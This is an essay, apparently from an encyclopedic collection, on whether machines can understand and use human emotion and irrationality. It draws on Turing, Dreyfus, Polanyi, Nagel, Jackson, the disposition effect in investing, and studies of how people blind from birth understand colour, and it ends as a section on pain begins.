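# Whether machines can understand and use human emotion and irrationality, and whether people understand their own reasoning

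## The question and the argument behind it

Whether a machine can understand human emotion and irrationality is a question in the philosophy of mind, in psychology and in artificial intelligence research. It has a neglected companion, which is how well people understand these things in themselves. The two belong together because the usual case against the machine rests on a contrast with people. A person has been afraid, has fallen in love, has made a foolish choice and regretted it. A computer has at most processed a description. Laid out in full, the case has four premises:

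1. People live their emotions and their irrationality in a body, and nobody can fully transcribe either.
2. A machine has only what someone has transcribed for it, so it cannot understand them.
3. What a machine cannot understand, it cannot use.
4. People, who live these things, do understand them.

If all four hold, no machine will grasp human feeling and folly, and no machine will be able to work on people through them.

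Transcribing an experience means putting it into a form a machine can process. This might mean recording its outward signs, such as a pulse or a tone of voice. It might also mean describing the experience in words or reproducing the state itself in some other system. Someone who thinks it is impossible to reproduce the state can still accept that machines can record its outward signs.

The computer scientist Peter Denning defends the first two premises in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. He argues that computers work only on what someone has encoded, so they lack tacit knowledge, which is everything people know but cannot put into words or symbols, including their feelings and perceptions. The publisher's announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, gives his example of a virtuoso violinist who plays beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how. A robot might copy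 the movements, but without a biological body it would not grasp how the musician feels. The neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry argued similarly in April 2025, in Bangor University's *We need to stop pretending AI is intelligent*. He wrote that AI has no understanding because it has no nerves, pain or pleasure, and that it cannot foresee a person's suffering or intuit a hidden motive.

Neither Thierry nor Denning would accept every claim on the list, though. Thierry also warns that the people behind such a system can use it as a weapon to control someone's behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot use what they do not understand, unless the people behind the system supply all the understanding. Denning concedes that how people hold tacit knowledge "is largely a mystery", which conflicts with the claim that people understand what they live. If the violinist cannot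 say how she plays, it is unclear in what sense she understands it.

A milder version of the argument treats the missing body as a gap that engineers might fill. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) separates external embodiment, which is physical interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal states. Current models lack the internal kind, and the paper recommends building it. On this view, the second premise is true of current machines but may not remain true.

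### An investor who will not sell

Suppose an investor bought a share at 100 and it now trades at 60. His reasons for buying it no longer hold, but he keeps it because selling would feel like admitting a mistake. When his wife asks why, he says he is waiting for the market to recover, and he believes it.

Many investors share his habit of holding losing investments too long and selling winning ones too soon, which economists call the disposition effect. Terrance Odean studied the trading records of 10,000 accounts at a large discount brokerage for *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1997; abstract reprinted by The Evidence-Based Investor) and found that the account holders strongly preferred to sell their winners. Neither a wish to rebalance their portfolios nor the higher cost of trading low-priced shares seemed to explain this preference, and the portfolios' later performance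 did not justify it. For taxable investments, the habit lowered their after-tax returns.

What would a machine have to know about this man? That depends on what it is supposed to do with him.

To predict that the investor will hold the stock, the machine needs the price he paid, today's price and a rule of thumb from records like Odean's. Its predictions will be right on average, though wrong about some investors. It can improve them by learning what shifts the habit. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026), a study of real trades by individual investors on the Chinese platform Xueqiu, found that the effect was weaker among a company's shareholders when the company became more transparent. The machine can do all this without any idea of shame. This ability to foresee what people will feel or do, and what would change it, is *predictive understanding*.

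Explaining the investor's choice takes more. He might be holding the share for tax reasons, because he has good evidence that the price will rise, or because he would be ashamed to turn a paper loss into a definite mistake of his own. He keeps the share in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions in new cases. If his brother had picked the share, the shame explanation suggests he would sell it sooner, while the tax explanation suggests no difference. *Inferential understanding* means grasping causes and reasons well enough to explain behavior and to handle new cases like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that understanding a thing requires grasping its cause. The entry also cites the philosopher Henk de Regt's warning that the feeling of having understood, which the investor has about himself,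 is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

*Acquaintance* is knowing what an experience is like by having had it. Many thinkers about history and society, including Wilhelm Dilthey and R. G. Collingwood, valued something close to it. On their view, a psychologist could map all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears exactly and still miss what it was like to be Lincoln. Their positivist critics replied that people often live through events they cannot explain afterwards, so reliving someone else's experience should not be expected to explain it either. Both sides seem right about what they are describing, which is a good reason to distinguish acquaintance from inferential understanding.

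A trading strategy can also try to exploit investors' irrationality. Alpha Architect's *Sell Winners Too Early and Hold Losers Too Long* (2014) reprints the abstract of a study that tested one on paper. If investors are slow to sell shares at a loss, prices should react too little to bad news about those shares, and if they are quick to sell shares at a gain, prices should react too little to good news. A strategy based on this reasoning, using data on fund holdings, prices and news, had monthly alphas of over 200 basis points, meaning that it returned over two percentage points a month more than its risk would explain.

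That strategy profits from the investor without changing him. The third premise requires a stronger sense of *use*, which is to change what a person feels, believes or does by relying on a regularity in that person's emotions or choices. A brokerage app would be using the investor in this sense if it displayed the words "not a loss until you sell" to keep him from closing his account.

The four premises fit together less neatly once these senses of "understand" are separated. The claim that a bodiless machine cannot understand shame is most plausible when "understand" means acquaintance. The claim that a machine cannot use what it does not understand is most plausible when the word means prediction, since someone who cannot foresee a reaction can hardly rely on it. The claim that people understand their own feelings is safe if it means acquaintance, but open to doubt in the other senses.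 The argument works only if it uses one sense throughout, and then at least one premise needs support that the others do not provide.

### What counts as emotion, irrationality and empathy

Neither philosophers nor scientists have an agreed definition of emotion, but they broadly agree that a typical episode has several components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises it as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her face changes, her attention narrows and she is ready to run. The investor's shame has the same structure on a smaller scale. He appraises the loss as proof of poor judgement, his stomach tightens, the shame hurts, and he closes the account page without pressing "sell".

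Theorists disagree about which component of emotion is essential, and the strength of the first premise depends heavily on the answer. If an emotion is essentially a feeling, a record of the other components leaves out the main one. If it is essentially an evaluation ("this loss shows I was a fool") or a motive, much of it can be put into a sentence fairly easily. Each of these traditions faces counterexamples, and none is generally accepted.

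Emotion and irrationality are also different subjects, although people have long paired them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Plato and Aristotle already treated the passions as an important source of irrational action, especially of acting against one's own better judgement. But Aristotle also thought that a virtuous person must feel emotions that fit their objects, so he did not consider emotion itself a failing. Irrationality here means departure from a stated standard of good reasoning or choice. The investor is irrational by the rule that only future returns should count, because the 100 he paid is gone whatever he does, but he may be doing fine if his aim is to sleep well this month.

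Departures from rationality are biases if they run in a consistent direction and noise if they scatter. A machine could learn a bias because it is a pattern, but it could not use noise to predict a single case. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises research in behavioural finance as suggesting that investors' irrationality follows certain systematic patterns. Irrational behaviour is therefore not necessarily unpredictable, and the first premise sometimes seems stronger than it is because people confuse the two.

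Psychologists split empathy along a similar line. Cognitive empathy is working out correctly what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response. The investor's wife may do both, while a con man might do only the first. *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations*, a systematic review, treats the two as partially separable. *(State) empathy* reports a recent argument that cognitive empathy cannot occur without affective empathy, because understanding another person's emotion requires representing it in one's own bodily state. This is an empirical version of the second premise, and it predicts that a system with no body should fail at both. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave standardised psychological tests to a range of language models and found them strong on cognitive empathy but well below people on affective empathy. That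 is evidence against the strict dependence, but only to the extent that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a program.

The fourth premise depends on introspection, which is a way of learning about one's own present or very recent mental states that others cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) uses the term more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Learning that you are angry by seeing your face in the mirror is not introspection, since anyone else could look. Nor is working out why you ended a relationship last month. By this standard, the investor can introspect the sting he feels as he looks at the price. It is much less clear whether he can introspect what keeps him from selling. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have no introspective access to the causes of their choices.

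### What the machine has to go on

The machine is now usually a language model. This is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict each word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Engineers don't write in rules about emotions such as shame. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People or other programs supply example answers and score the network's attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

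The second premise is therefore roughly right about the text models are trained on, but less obviously right about how they can behave as a result. People have written at length about bad investments and how it felt to hold them, and *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) notes that the training text includes financial history, investor sentiment and accounts of how markets reacted. When the researchers had language models trade in a simulated market, the models showed the disposition effect, even after the analysis accounted for what they expected prices to do. The pattern evidently carries over through written text, but the experiment was not designed to test whether any of the feeling does too.

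*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yildirim and Paul call what such a system has "instrumental knowledge". On their account, the system grasps statistical connections well enough to make useful predictions, but it lacks the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have.

### Turing's version of the dispute

Most of these arguments appeared in print before any program existed to argue about. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He then discussed the objections he expected.

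The "argument from consciousness" came from a 1949 lecture by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Jefferson allowed that a machine might signal grief, but he considered that an easy contrivance. Turing replied that, on the strictest reading of this demand, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, yet we keep to a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of the sonnet-writing machine. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine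 replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance.

Language models now routinely produce answers of this kind. The exchange illustrates inferential understanding fairly well, since the machine has to know how people feel about winter and about compliments. But it does not show that the machine has "felt" anything, as Jefferson required. Turing more or less admitted this. He granted that consciousness is mysterious and denied only that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his own question.

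Under "various disabilities", Turing collected things that people said no machine would ever do. His list has separate entries for "fall in love", which concerns feeling an emotion, and "make some one fall in love with it", which concerns using one. The third premise does not separate the two as carefully. He thought people reached such verdicts by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, narrow in purpose and very short of storage. He conceded that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream may sound frivolous but contributes to other disabilities, such as the difficulty of friendship between a person and a machine, so a missing feeling can affect behaviour.

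Another entry is that machines could not make mistakes. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as a part breaking, from errors of conclusion, such as a working machine drawing a false inference. Any machine that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion. He expected a machine that learned, instead of following a finished program, to pick up "human fallibility" without special coaching. The trading models appear to be an example of this.

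The objection closest to the first premise is what Turing called the argument from informality of behaviour. Nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every situation, such as when red and green traffic lights come on together, so the objectors conclude that people are not machines. Turing accepted the observation but rejected the inference because it confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. *Rules of conduct* are precepts such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can act on and be conscious of. *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The lack of a complete set of rules does not show a lack of laws, and because laws can be found only by observation, nobody can ever be sure that there are none. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who became the best-known critic of early AI, later emphasised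 the lack of a complete set of rules.

Turing argued that a system can follow strict laws that its observers can't work out, and he supported this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. When given one sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next. The same difficulty also weakens his own position, since a machine that observed people might fail to find the laws they follow. Observers of the disposition effect were fortunate that the pattern is coarse enough to show up in brokerage records.

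The investor can state his rule, which is to wait for the market to recover before he sells, and he thinks he is following it. In Odean's records, people sell their winners more readily than their losers, a pattern the investor may never have heard of. If that pattern is closer to what moves him, it is not obvious that being subject to it gives him any advantage in discovering it.

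## Whether lived experience can be written down for a machine

The first premise mixes three separate claims, one for each sense of transcription: that nobody can record an emotion's signs, describe it fully or reproduce it. When the investor has his account page open at eleven at night, his watch records his pulse, and the brokerage's server records that he opened the sell form and closed it again. He might write to his brother that he feels sick about the whole thing, which describes the emotion, but only sketchily. Whether an engineer could build something that also feels sick about it is a separate question.

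An experience is sometimes easier to reproduce than to describe. Most people cannot describe the smell of coffee to someone who has never smelled it, but they can easily give a guest the experience by making a pot.

The claim about recording is the weakest, since instruments detect signs that even the person misses. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi describes an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical current a million times. How much such signs reveal about an emotion is harder to settle, but philosophers who argue for the first premise mostly grant that machines can record them, and their arguments concern description and reproduction.

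### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi started from ordinary skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she may even be wrong about how she does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing *focal* awareness, which is of whatever a person is attending to, from *subsidiary* awareness, which is of the things she relies on while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments. If she turned her attention to the adjustments, she would start to wobble. Her knowledge is tacit to the extent that she cannot say what she is relying on.

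He applied the same account to emotion. People recognise moods in faces every day but can say only vaguely which signs they go by. Familiar faces are just as hard to describe. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking about. The film recorded more than the photographs had, and Fuchs could recognise the man from it without having to say what he was looking for.

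This is good evidence that people cannot fully describe what they know, but someone else might still be able to describe it. Polanyi reports an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters knew which syllables they had followed with a shock.

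Polanyi thought that analysis of a skill from the outside would always be incomplete. A motion study can identify some of a cyclist's movements, but a pupil who learned each one separately would still have to discover how to combine them. Any teacher's instructions leave a similar gap, which the pupil closes through intelligent effort.

This makes his account hard to use in support of the first premise. He holds that people routinely pass on knowledge nobody can state, through examples and practice. If a pupil can learn this way, perhaps a machine can too, and the example of the cyclist doesn't settle whether it could.

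### Dreyfus's case against programmed intelligence

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. As Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, tells it, his students informed him that the computer had made the theories of knowledge he was teaching obsolete. The AI researchers they had in mind were writing facts and rules into computers by hand. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed four assumptions to them:

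1. The *biological* assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using some equivalent of on/off switches.
2. The *psychological* assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
3. The *epistemological* assumption is that all knowledge can be formalised, so that logical relations can express whatever anyone understands.
4. The *ontological* assumption is that the world consists of facts that are logically independent of one another, so that a programmer could in principle list everything relevant without mentioning any situation.

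Dreyfus left the biological assumption to neuroscience, where he thought the evidence was against it. A single nerve impulse is all or nothing, like a switch. But if the rate of the impulses carries information, the brain works with continuous quantities, as an analogue device does.

Dreyfus argued against the psychological assumption by pointing out that people who play chess or hold a conversation don't seem, to themselves or to observers, to be following strict rules. If they followed rules unconsciously, they would need further rules for applying the first ones, and so on without end. A defender could stop the regress by saying that people apply the lowest rules without instructions. Dreyfus replied that if people can do that, there is no reason to insist that skilled behaviour rests on rules at all.

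The epistemological assumption bears most directly on the first premise, which more or less denies it. An engineer needs only some set of rules that reproduces what people do, whether or not people follow rules themselves. Dreyfus objected that a rule applies only in a context. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight, so a program must identify which situation it is in. It has to use other features of the scene, but their significance also depends on a context, which the program needs yet another rule to identify. People avoid this regress because they are always in a context already, as when someone picks up a knife in the kitchen after coming in to make dinner.

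The ontological assumption then fails as well, because the facts to list depend on what people are trying to do. A share price of 60 is a loss to the investor because he paid 100, and a humiliation if he boasted about the purchase at a family party. Dreyfus argued that to prepare a program for every such case, the programmer would have to spell out everything he takes for granted as a human being.

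Dreyfus thought that people get their sense of a situation from their bodies. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until, at some point, her body takes over. He believed she had then acquired a flexible readiness to respond, rather than merely pushed the rules into her unconscious. In his account, this readiness gives her a partly indefinite expectation of what comes next. The expectation carries over from one sense or limb to another, and it affects how she perceives details. His example of this effect on perception is someone who reaches for a glass of water, gets milk by mistake, and finds that the first sip tastes of neither.

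The question also extends to bodily needs and, through them, to emotion. Herbert Simon and Walter Reitman, two early AI researchers, had proposed programs in which an "emotion" could interrupt one task in favour of another. Dreyfus objected that emotions accompany and guide thinking the whole time. He also denied that anyone could give a machine a list of human needs, because people find out what they need by having the need satisfied. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, so a complete list of his needs from the week before would correctly have left her out. Afterwards it seems to him that he had been missing her all along.

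Dreyfus concluded that people organise their world through their bodily capacities and needs, and that there is "no reason to suppose" that such a world is accessible by any other means. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that another means exists, but it doesn't prove that none does.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that Dreyfus had conflated an ability with an experience. The ability to tell what is relevant from what isn't is a large part of solving a problem, so saying that machines lack it only says that they cannot solve such problems, without explaining why. The reviewer granted that a machine might never experience a problem suddenly making sense, but saw little reason to think that it would need to. The reviewer also asked why the human habits at which the regress of rules stops should be inexplicable. If someone can explain them, a program might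 include an adequate version of them.

The claim about the body is also ambiguous, and Brey separates two readings. If it means that intelligence is spread through the whole body, it is implausible for abstract thought, since people who are paralysed or have lost limbs can still reason. It is more plausible if it means that intelligence can develop only with the help of a body, because children first apply numbers to objects they can handle and words to things they can see. But this evidence about children doesn't settle whether intelligence could develop another way.

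Dreyfus was less sceptical about reproducing the state itself than people might expect. He objected to the digital computer, but assumed that someone could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, from components "sufficiently like those which make up a human being".

### Weizenbaum on being brought up human

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers will not learn from the world as a child does, so their intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns. He set no upper limit on how intelligent they might become, but he held that people know some things because they have a human body and others only because other people have treated them as human beings. He recalled how he and his wife used to stand over their sleeping children, understanding each other without a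 word.

*The Limits of Computation* returns to Weizenbaum's book to make sense of ChatGPT, and connects the book with the idea that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions. That idea counts mainly against programs built from logical rules, while the separate point about upbringing would apply to any machine that nobody had raised as a child, however it worked.

Weizenbaum's argument supports a limit on what description can convey, because no account of a childhood is a substitute for having had one. It is less clear how much a machine would miss. Someone who moves to a new country at forty may come to understand it better than many natives, though unlike the machine, that person did have a childhood.

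### Learning without stated rules

The best reply to Dreyfus is that although nobody can state the rules, nobody has to, because a neural network learns from examples, as language models do from text.

Dreyfus himself described an early network called NETtalk, which researchers trained to read English aloud, in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). They gave it several pages of text and, for every string of seven characters, the correct pronunciation of the middle one. At first its speech sounded like noise, but after many hours of training a native speaker could easily understand it. The researchers looked inside the network for the features it had learned to use and found none that stayed the same across training runs. Researchers have since found recognisable concepts inside much larger networks, but nobody had to write those concepts in.

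A recording can carry knowledge that no description captures. A recording of a violinist contains the results of her skill, even though neither she nor the sound engineer can explain how she plays. Computers may therefore be able to learn things that no one can put into words, even if Denning is right that they work only on what someone has encoded.

Networks trained on examples can now do many of the tasks that Dreyfus thought out of reach. His 1972 book has a table of intelligent activities in which the hardest group includes translating a natural language and recognising varied and distorted patterns. In the row for the kind of program that could do them, he wrote "None". Trained networks now do both routinely. But the book criticised attempts to program a finished adult intelligence, and he left open whether a computer might start out like a child and learn.

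Hubert Dreyfus returned to the subject in 1988 with *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, written with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist. They welcomed the possibility that neural networks would show that people can act intelligently without a theory of the world. Their new worry was generalisation. A network should treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but any set of examples fits more than one definition of the type. Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 book illustrates this with an unsourced story about an army network that learned to spot tanks in photographs of a forest but failed on new pictures. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had apparently learned to detect shadows.

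The Dreyfus brothers concluded that a network learning from its own experience would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body that could be injured. Hubert Dreyfus had argued in 1972 that having a body makes rules unnecessary. The brothers were now arguing that a network would also need a body to learn the right lesson from examples.

Dreyfus made the same argument against reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of being told the correct action. He was impressed by a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player after hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But the rules of backgammon define winning. For human conduct, he argued, a programmer would need a rule for how satisfying each possible act would be in each situation. People have no such rule and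 don't need one, because their needs and emotions give them a direct sense of what is appropriate.

Developers of language models get around this by training the models on people's ratings of text. A rater can tell that a letter of condolence is tactless without having a rule for tact, and after enough ratings the model writes fewer tactless letters. The raters draw on their emotions and upbringing, which Dreyfus said such judgments require, but the machine doesn't need to have either.

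Something similar probably explains why language models generalise so much better than Dreyfus expected. The people who wrote the text had bodies, needs and childhoods. Their sense of which things are alike, and of what is embarrassing or worth mentioning, shaped which words they put together, and the model learns from those words. Dreyfus could answer that this intelligence is borrowed. He wrote in 1992 that when a person picks the examples, the person "is furnishing the intelligence". That may well be right, and it would be a reason not to give the machine much credit. But it doesn't support the first premise, because a machine can borrow only what has somehow been recorded.

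A more serious limit is that a network cannot learn a skill that leaves no trace in any text, image or measurement. Some traces are misleading. The investor tells everyone that he is waiting for the market to recover, and a model trained on such remarks learns his excuse as well as his habit.

By 2007 Dreyfus had found a computer model of the brain that he liked. It was the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how a rabbit's brain responds to a smell according to what the smell means to the rabbit, such as food. Dreyfus thought that work of this kind might explain how animals pick out what is relevant. To get human intelligence, he added, programmers would also have to include "a model of a body very much like ours", with its needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and he saw no chance of that happening. But his objection had changed since 1972, when he argued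 that a digital machine could not simulate human needs because they are never completely definite. In 2007 he objected that the machine would need an impossibly detailed description of them, which sounds more like a practical difficulty than a barrier in principle.

Defenders of embodiment today put more weight on processes inside the body. Those who propose building internal embodiment into models expect engineers to supply what is missing. Denning is less hopeful. His example of the robot violinist moves the dispute away from skill, because if the robot plays as well as the human violinist, no one can hear what it lacks.

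### Felt quality

In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that some facts about experience are tied to a point of view. Bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their own shrieks. There is presumably something it is like to perceive the world that way, and studying the bat's nervous system doesn't tell us what. One way to set out his reasoning is this:

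1. To grasp what an experience is like, one must be able to take up the point of view of the creature that has it, or one similar enough.
2. An objective description is one that creatures with very different points of view can understand equally well.
3. An objective description of an experience therefore leaves out what it is like.

Nagel thought nobody yet understood how experience could be physical, but he did not conclude that the mind is non-physical. He also suggested that people might develop better concepts for describing the structure of an experience to those who cannot have it, though he expected such descriptions to leave something out.

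Frank Jackson drew a stronger conclusion in 1982. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing colour.
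2. When she sees red, she learns something about what seeing red is like.
3. There are therefore facts about seeing colour that are not physical facts.

David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something when she sees red but denied that it is a fact. On his *ability hypothesis*, knowing what an experience is like consists in being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Mary acquires these abilities when she sees red, much as someone learns to ride a bicycle after years of reading about bicycles. This accounts for the puzzle, because a person can have all the information about cycling and still be unable to ride. A common objection is that someone can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. A person looking at a particular shade of red knows what it is like at that moment, even if she couldn't call it to mind or pick it out from similar shades a minute later.

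Other philosophers say that Mary does gain knowledge, but of a fact she already knew in another form. Suppose a man in hospital reads on a chart that the patient in bed twelve has a broken rib, and then realises that he is the patient in bed twelve. He has learned something important, although he already knew about the broken rib. In the same way, Mary used to think about the experience of red in scientific terms, and she can now think about it by bringing the experience itself to mind. Critics reply that this second way of thinking itself needs explaining. Jackson eventually gave up his own conclusion and accepted that all facts are physical.

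The first premise doesn't depend on whether Mary gains a fact, an ability or a new way of thinking, because in each case she didn't get it from the books. A few philosophers deny even this. Daniel Dennett argued that if she knew everything physical, she could work out in advance how red would look to her, and nobody could trick her with a blue banana. This may be hard to believe partly because it is hard to imagine knowing everything physical.

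If we set Dennett's view aside, Nagel's and Jackson's arguments support the claim that a description cannot convey what an experience is like, or provide what we earlier called acquaintance. They support this claim only for the felt part of an emotion, not for any judgement that comes with it.

They don't support the claim about recording, since Jackson stipulates that Mary has every measurement anyone could want. Nor do they show that nobody can reproduce the state, since Mary enters it by seeing a ripe tomato. She has human eyes and a human brain, and a language model has neither, so the example doesn't show that a machine could have the experience. But showing that a machine couldn't have it would take a further claim about what feeling depends on, such as living tissue. Lewis allowed that, in principle, brain surgery might give someone the same abilities without the experience. Nagel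 remarked in a footnote that perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, though he didn't think analysing the concept of experience could settle it.

A machine that has read everything people have written about shame is, at worst, in Mary's position before she leaves the room. Mary has never seen red, but she could still explain why some people confuse it with green and predict which drivers will have trouble with a traffic light.

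## Whether one must have had an experience to understand it

Mary is imaginary, but many real people know an experience only from what others tell them. People born blind have never seen a colour, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. According to the second premise, a machine cannot understand what it has only had described to it. If that is because description is never enough, these people should also have trouble understanding at least the experience they lack.

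How much trouble to expect depends on how people understand one another in the first place, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Simulation and theory

According to the *simulation theory*, we work out what others think or feel by imagining ourselves in their situation and seeing how our own minds respond (*Folk psychology as mental simulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017). The investor's wife imagines having boasted about a share that then fell from 100 to 60, and notices that she would hate to sell. She doesn't need any general information about how investors think. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the modern version in 1986, though according to the same entry, Gordon traces the idea back to what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy.

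The rival account is called *theory theory*. It holds that people have general beliefs about how minds work, most of which they couldn't state, and that they apply these beliefs much as a mechanic applies what she knows about engines. The wife knows that people dislike admitting mistakes, especially in front of relatives, and that her husband boasted at a family party. She infers that he is ashamed, and she could do so even if she had never been ashamed of anything.

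A person might well use both methods. But *Folk psychology* (2011), a reprinted paper on the dispute, rejects the simulation theory as very implausible given the evidence. Irrationality is an awkward case for the simulation theory. If the wife imagined herself in her husband's situation, she should foresee that he will hold on to the share even if she has never heard of the disposition effect, since she probably has the same habit. But imagining a loss is not much like having one, and if she imagines it calmly, she may conclude that she would sell. A theory that included the bias would serve her better here.

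The second premise looks strong if simulation is the only method, because a machine that has never felt shame has no experience of it to base a simulation on. But if a theory is enough, a machine could in principle learn one from books.

### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind man might correctly repeat that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" was the word for how a marigold feels to the touch. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses Locke's report of a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

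Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested Locke's view with 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults. The participants worked with animal names, which the blind group read in Braille. They arranged some of the animals by size and by height, and sorted 30 of them into piles, first by one feature and then by another.

On average, the blind and sighted groups put the animals in nearly the same order of size. Their piles also matched fairly well for shape, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement), and for skin texture, at 0.77. The correlation for colour was only 0.35. Sighted participants made separate piles for white animals, pink animals and so on, but the blind participants' piles showed no such grouping.

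The blind participants did worst on colour, the feature that people find easiest to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and inconsistent. This suggests that the blind participants' errors don't come from learning what things look like through incomplete descriptions, because they should then know most about whatever is easiest to describe.

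Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot, while most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. Inference sometimes made the blind participants more accurate than the sighted ones. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said they have scales, while 75% of the sighted ones said skin.

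Locke could reply that blind people know shapes by touch, so "round" means the same to them as to anyone else, but "white" might be only a word they associate with "polar bear". The researchers admit that their data can't rule this out.

Kim, Bedny and others followed this up in 2021 with questions about why things have the colours they do. Their experiments, described in Barratt (2021), *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. Practically all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and were less sure about two books. They drew the same distinctions among objects the experimenters had made up, such as a green gem that the people of a remote island used for power. No participant could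 have remembered a description of the gem's usual colour, so they must have been reasoning from some general idea of what colours are for.

The explanations were similar too. For things like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and about a quarter to visibility. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) gives an example that is especially hard to reconcile with Locke's view. Blind people who said that polar bears are black explained that this would help the bears absorb heat and stay warm. They had the colour wrong, but someone who thought "black" was a texture would be unlikely to give that reason.

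Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts. This is roughly the opposite of what Locke expected, but her claim is about inferential understanding. The tasks didn't test whether blind people know what yellow looks like, and presumably they don't, so Locke may still have been right about acquaintance.

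Blind and sighted people also seem to reach their similar answers in different ways. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reviews a brain-imaging experiment in which participants judged how alike colours are. Activity in the visual cortex reflected the colours' similarity in sighted people, while activity in regions associated with language reflected it in blind people.

Even the feelings people connect with colours may depend heavily on language. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition link colours to emotions much as everyone else does, whether they see the colour or only its name. They still see some colours, so this is a weaker test than total blindness, but it suggests that people can learn what red is supposed to feel like without the usual experience of red.

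### Pain that one has never felt

Pain is closer to emotion than colour is, because it feels bad and makes people want it to stop. A few people grow up with abnormal pain fibres and never feel physical pain as others do. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how well these patients judge other people's pain.

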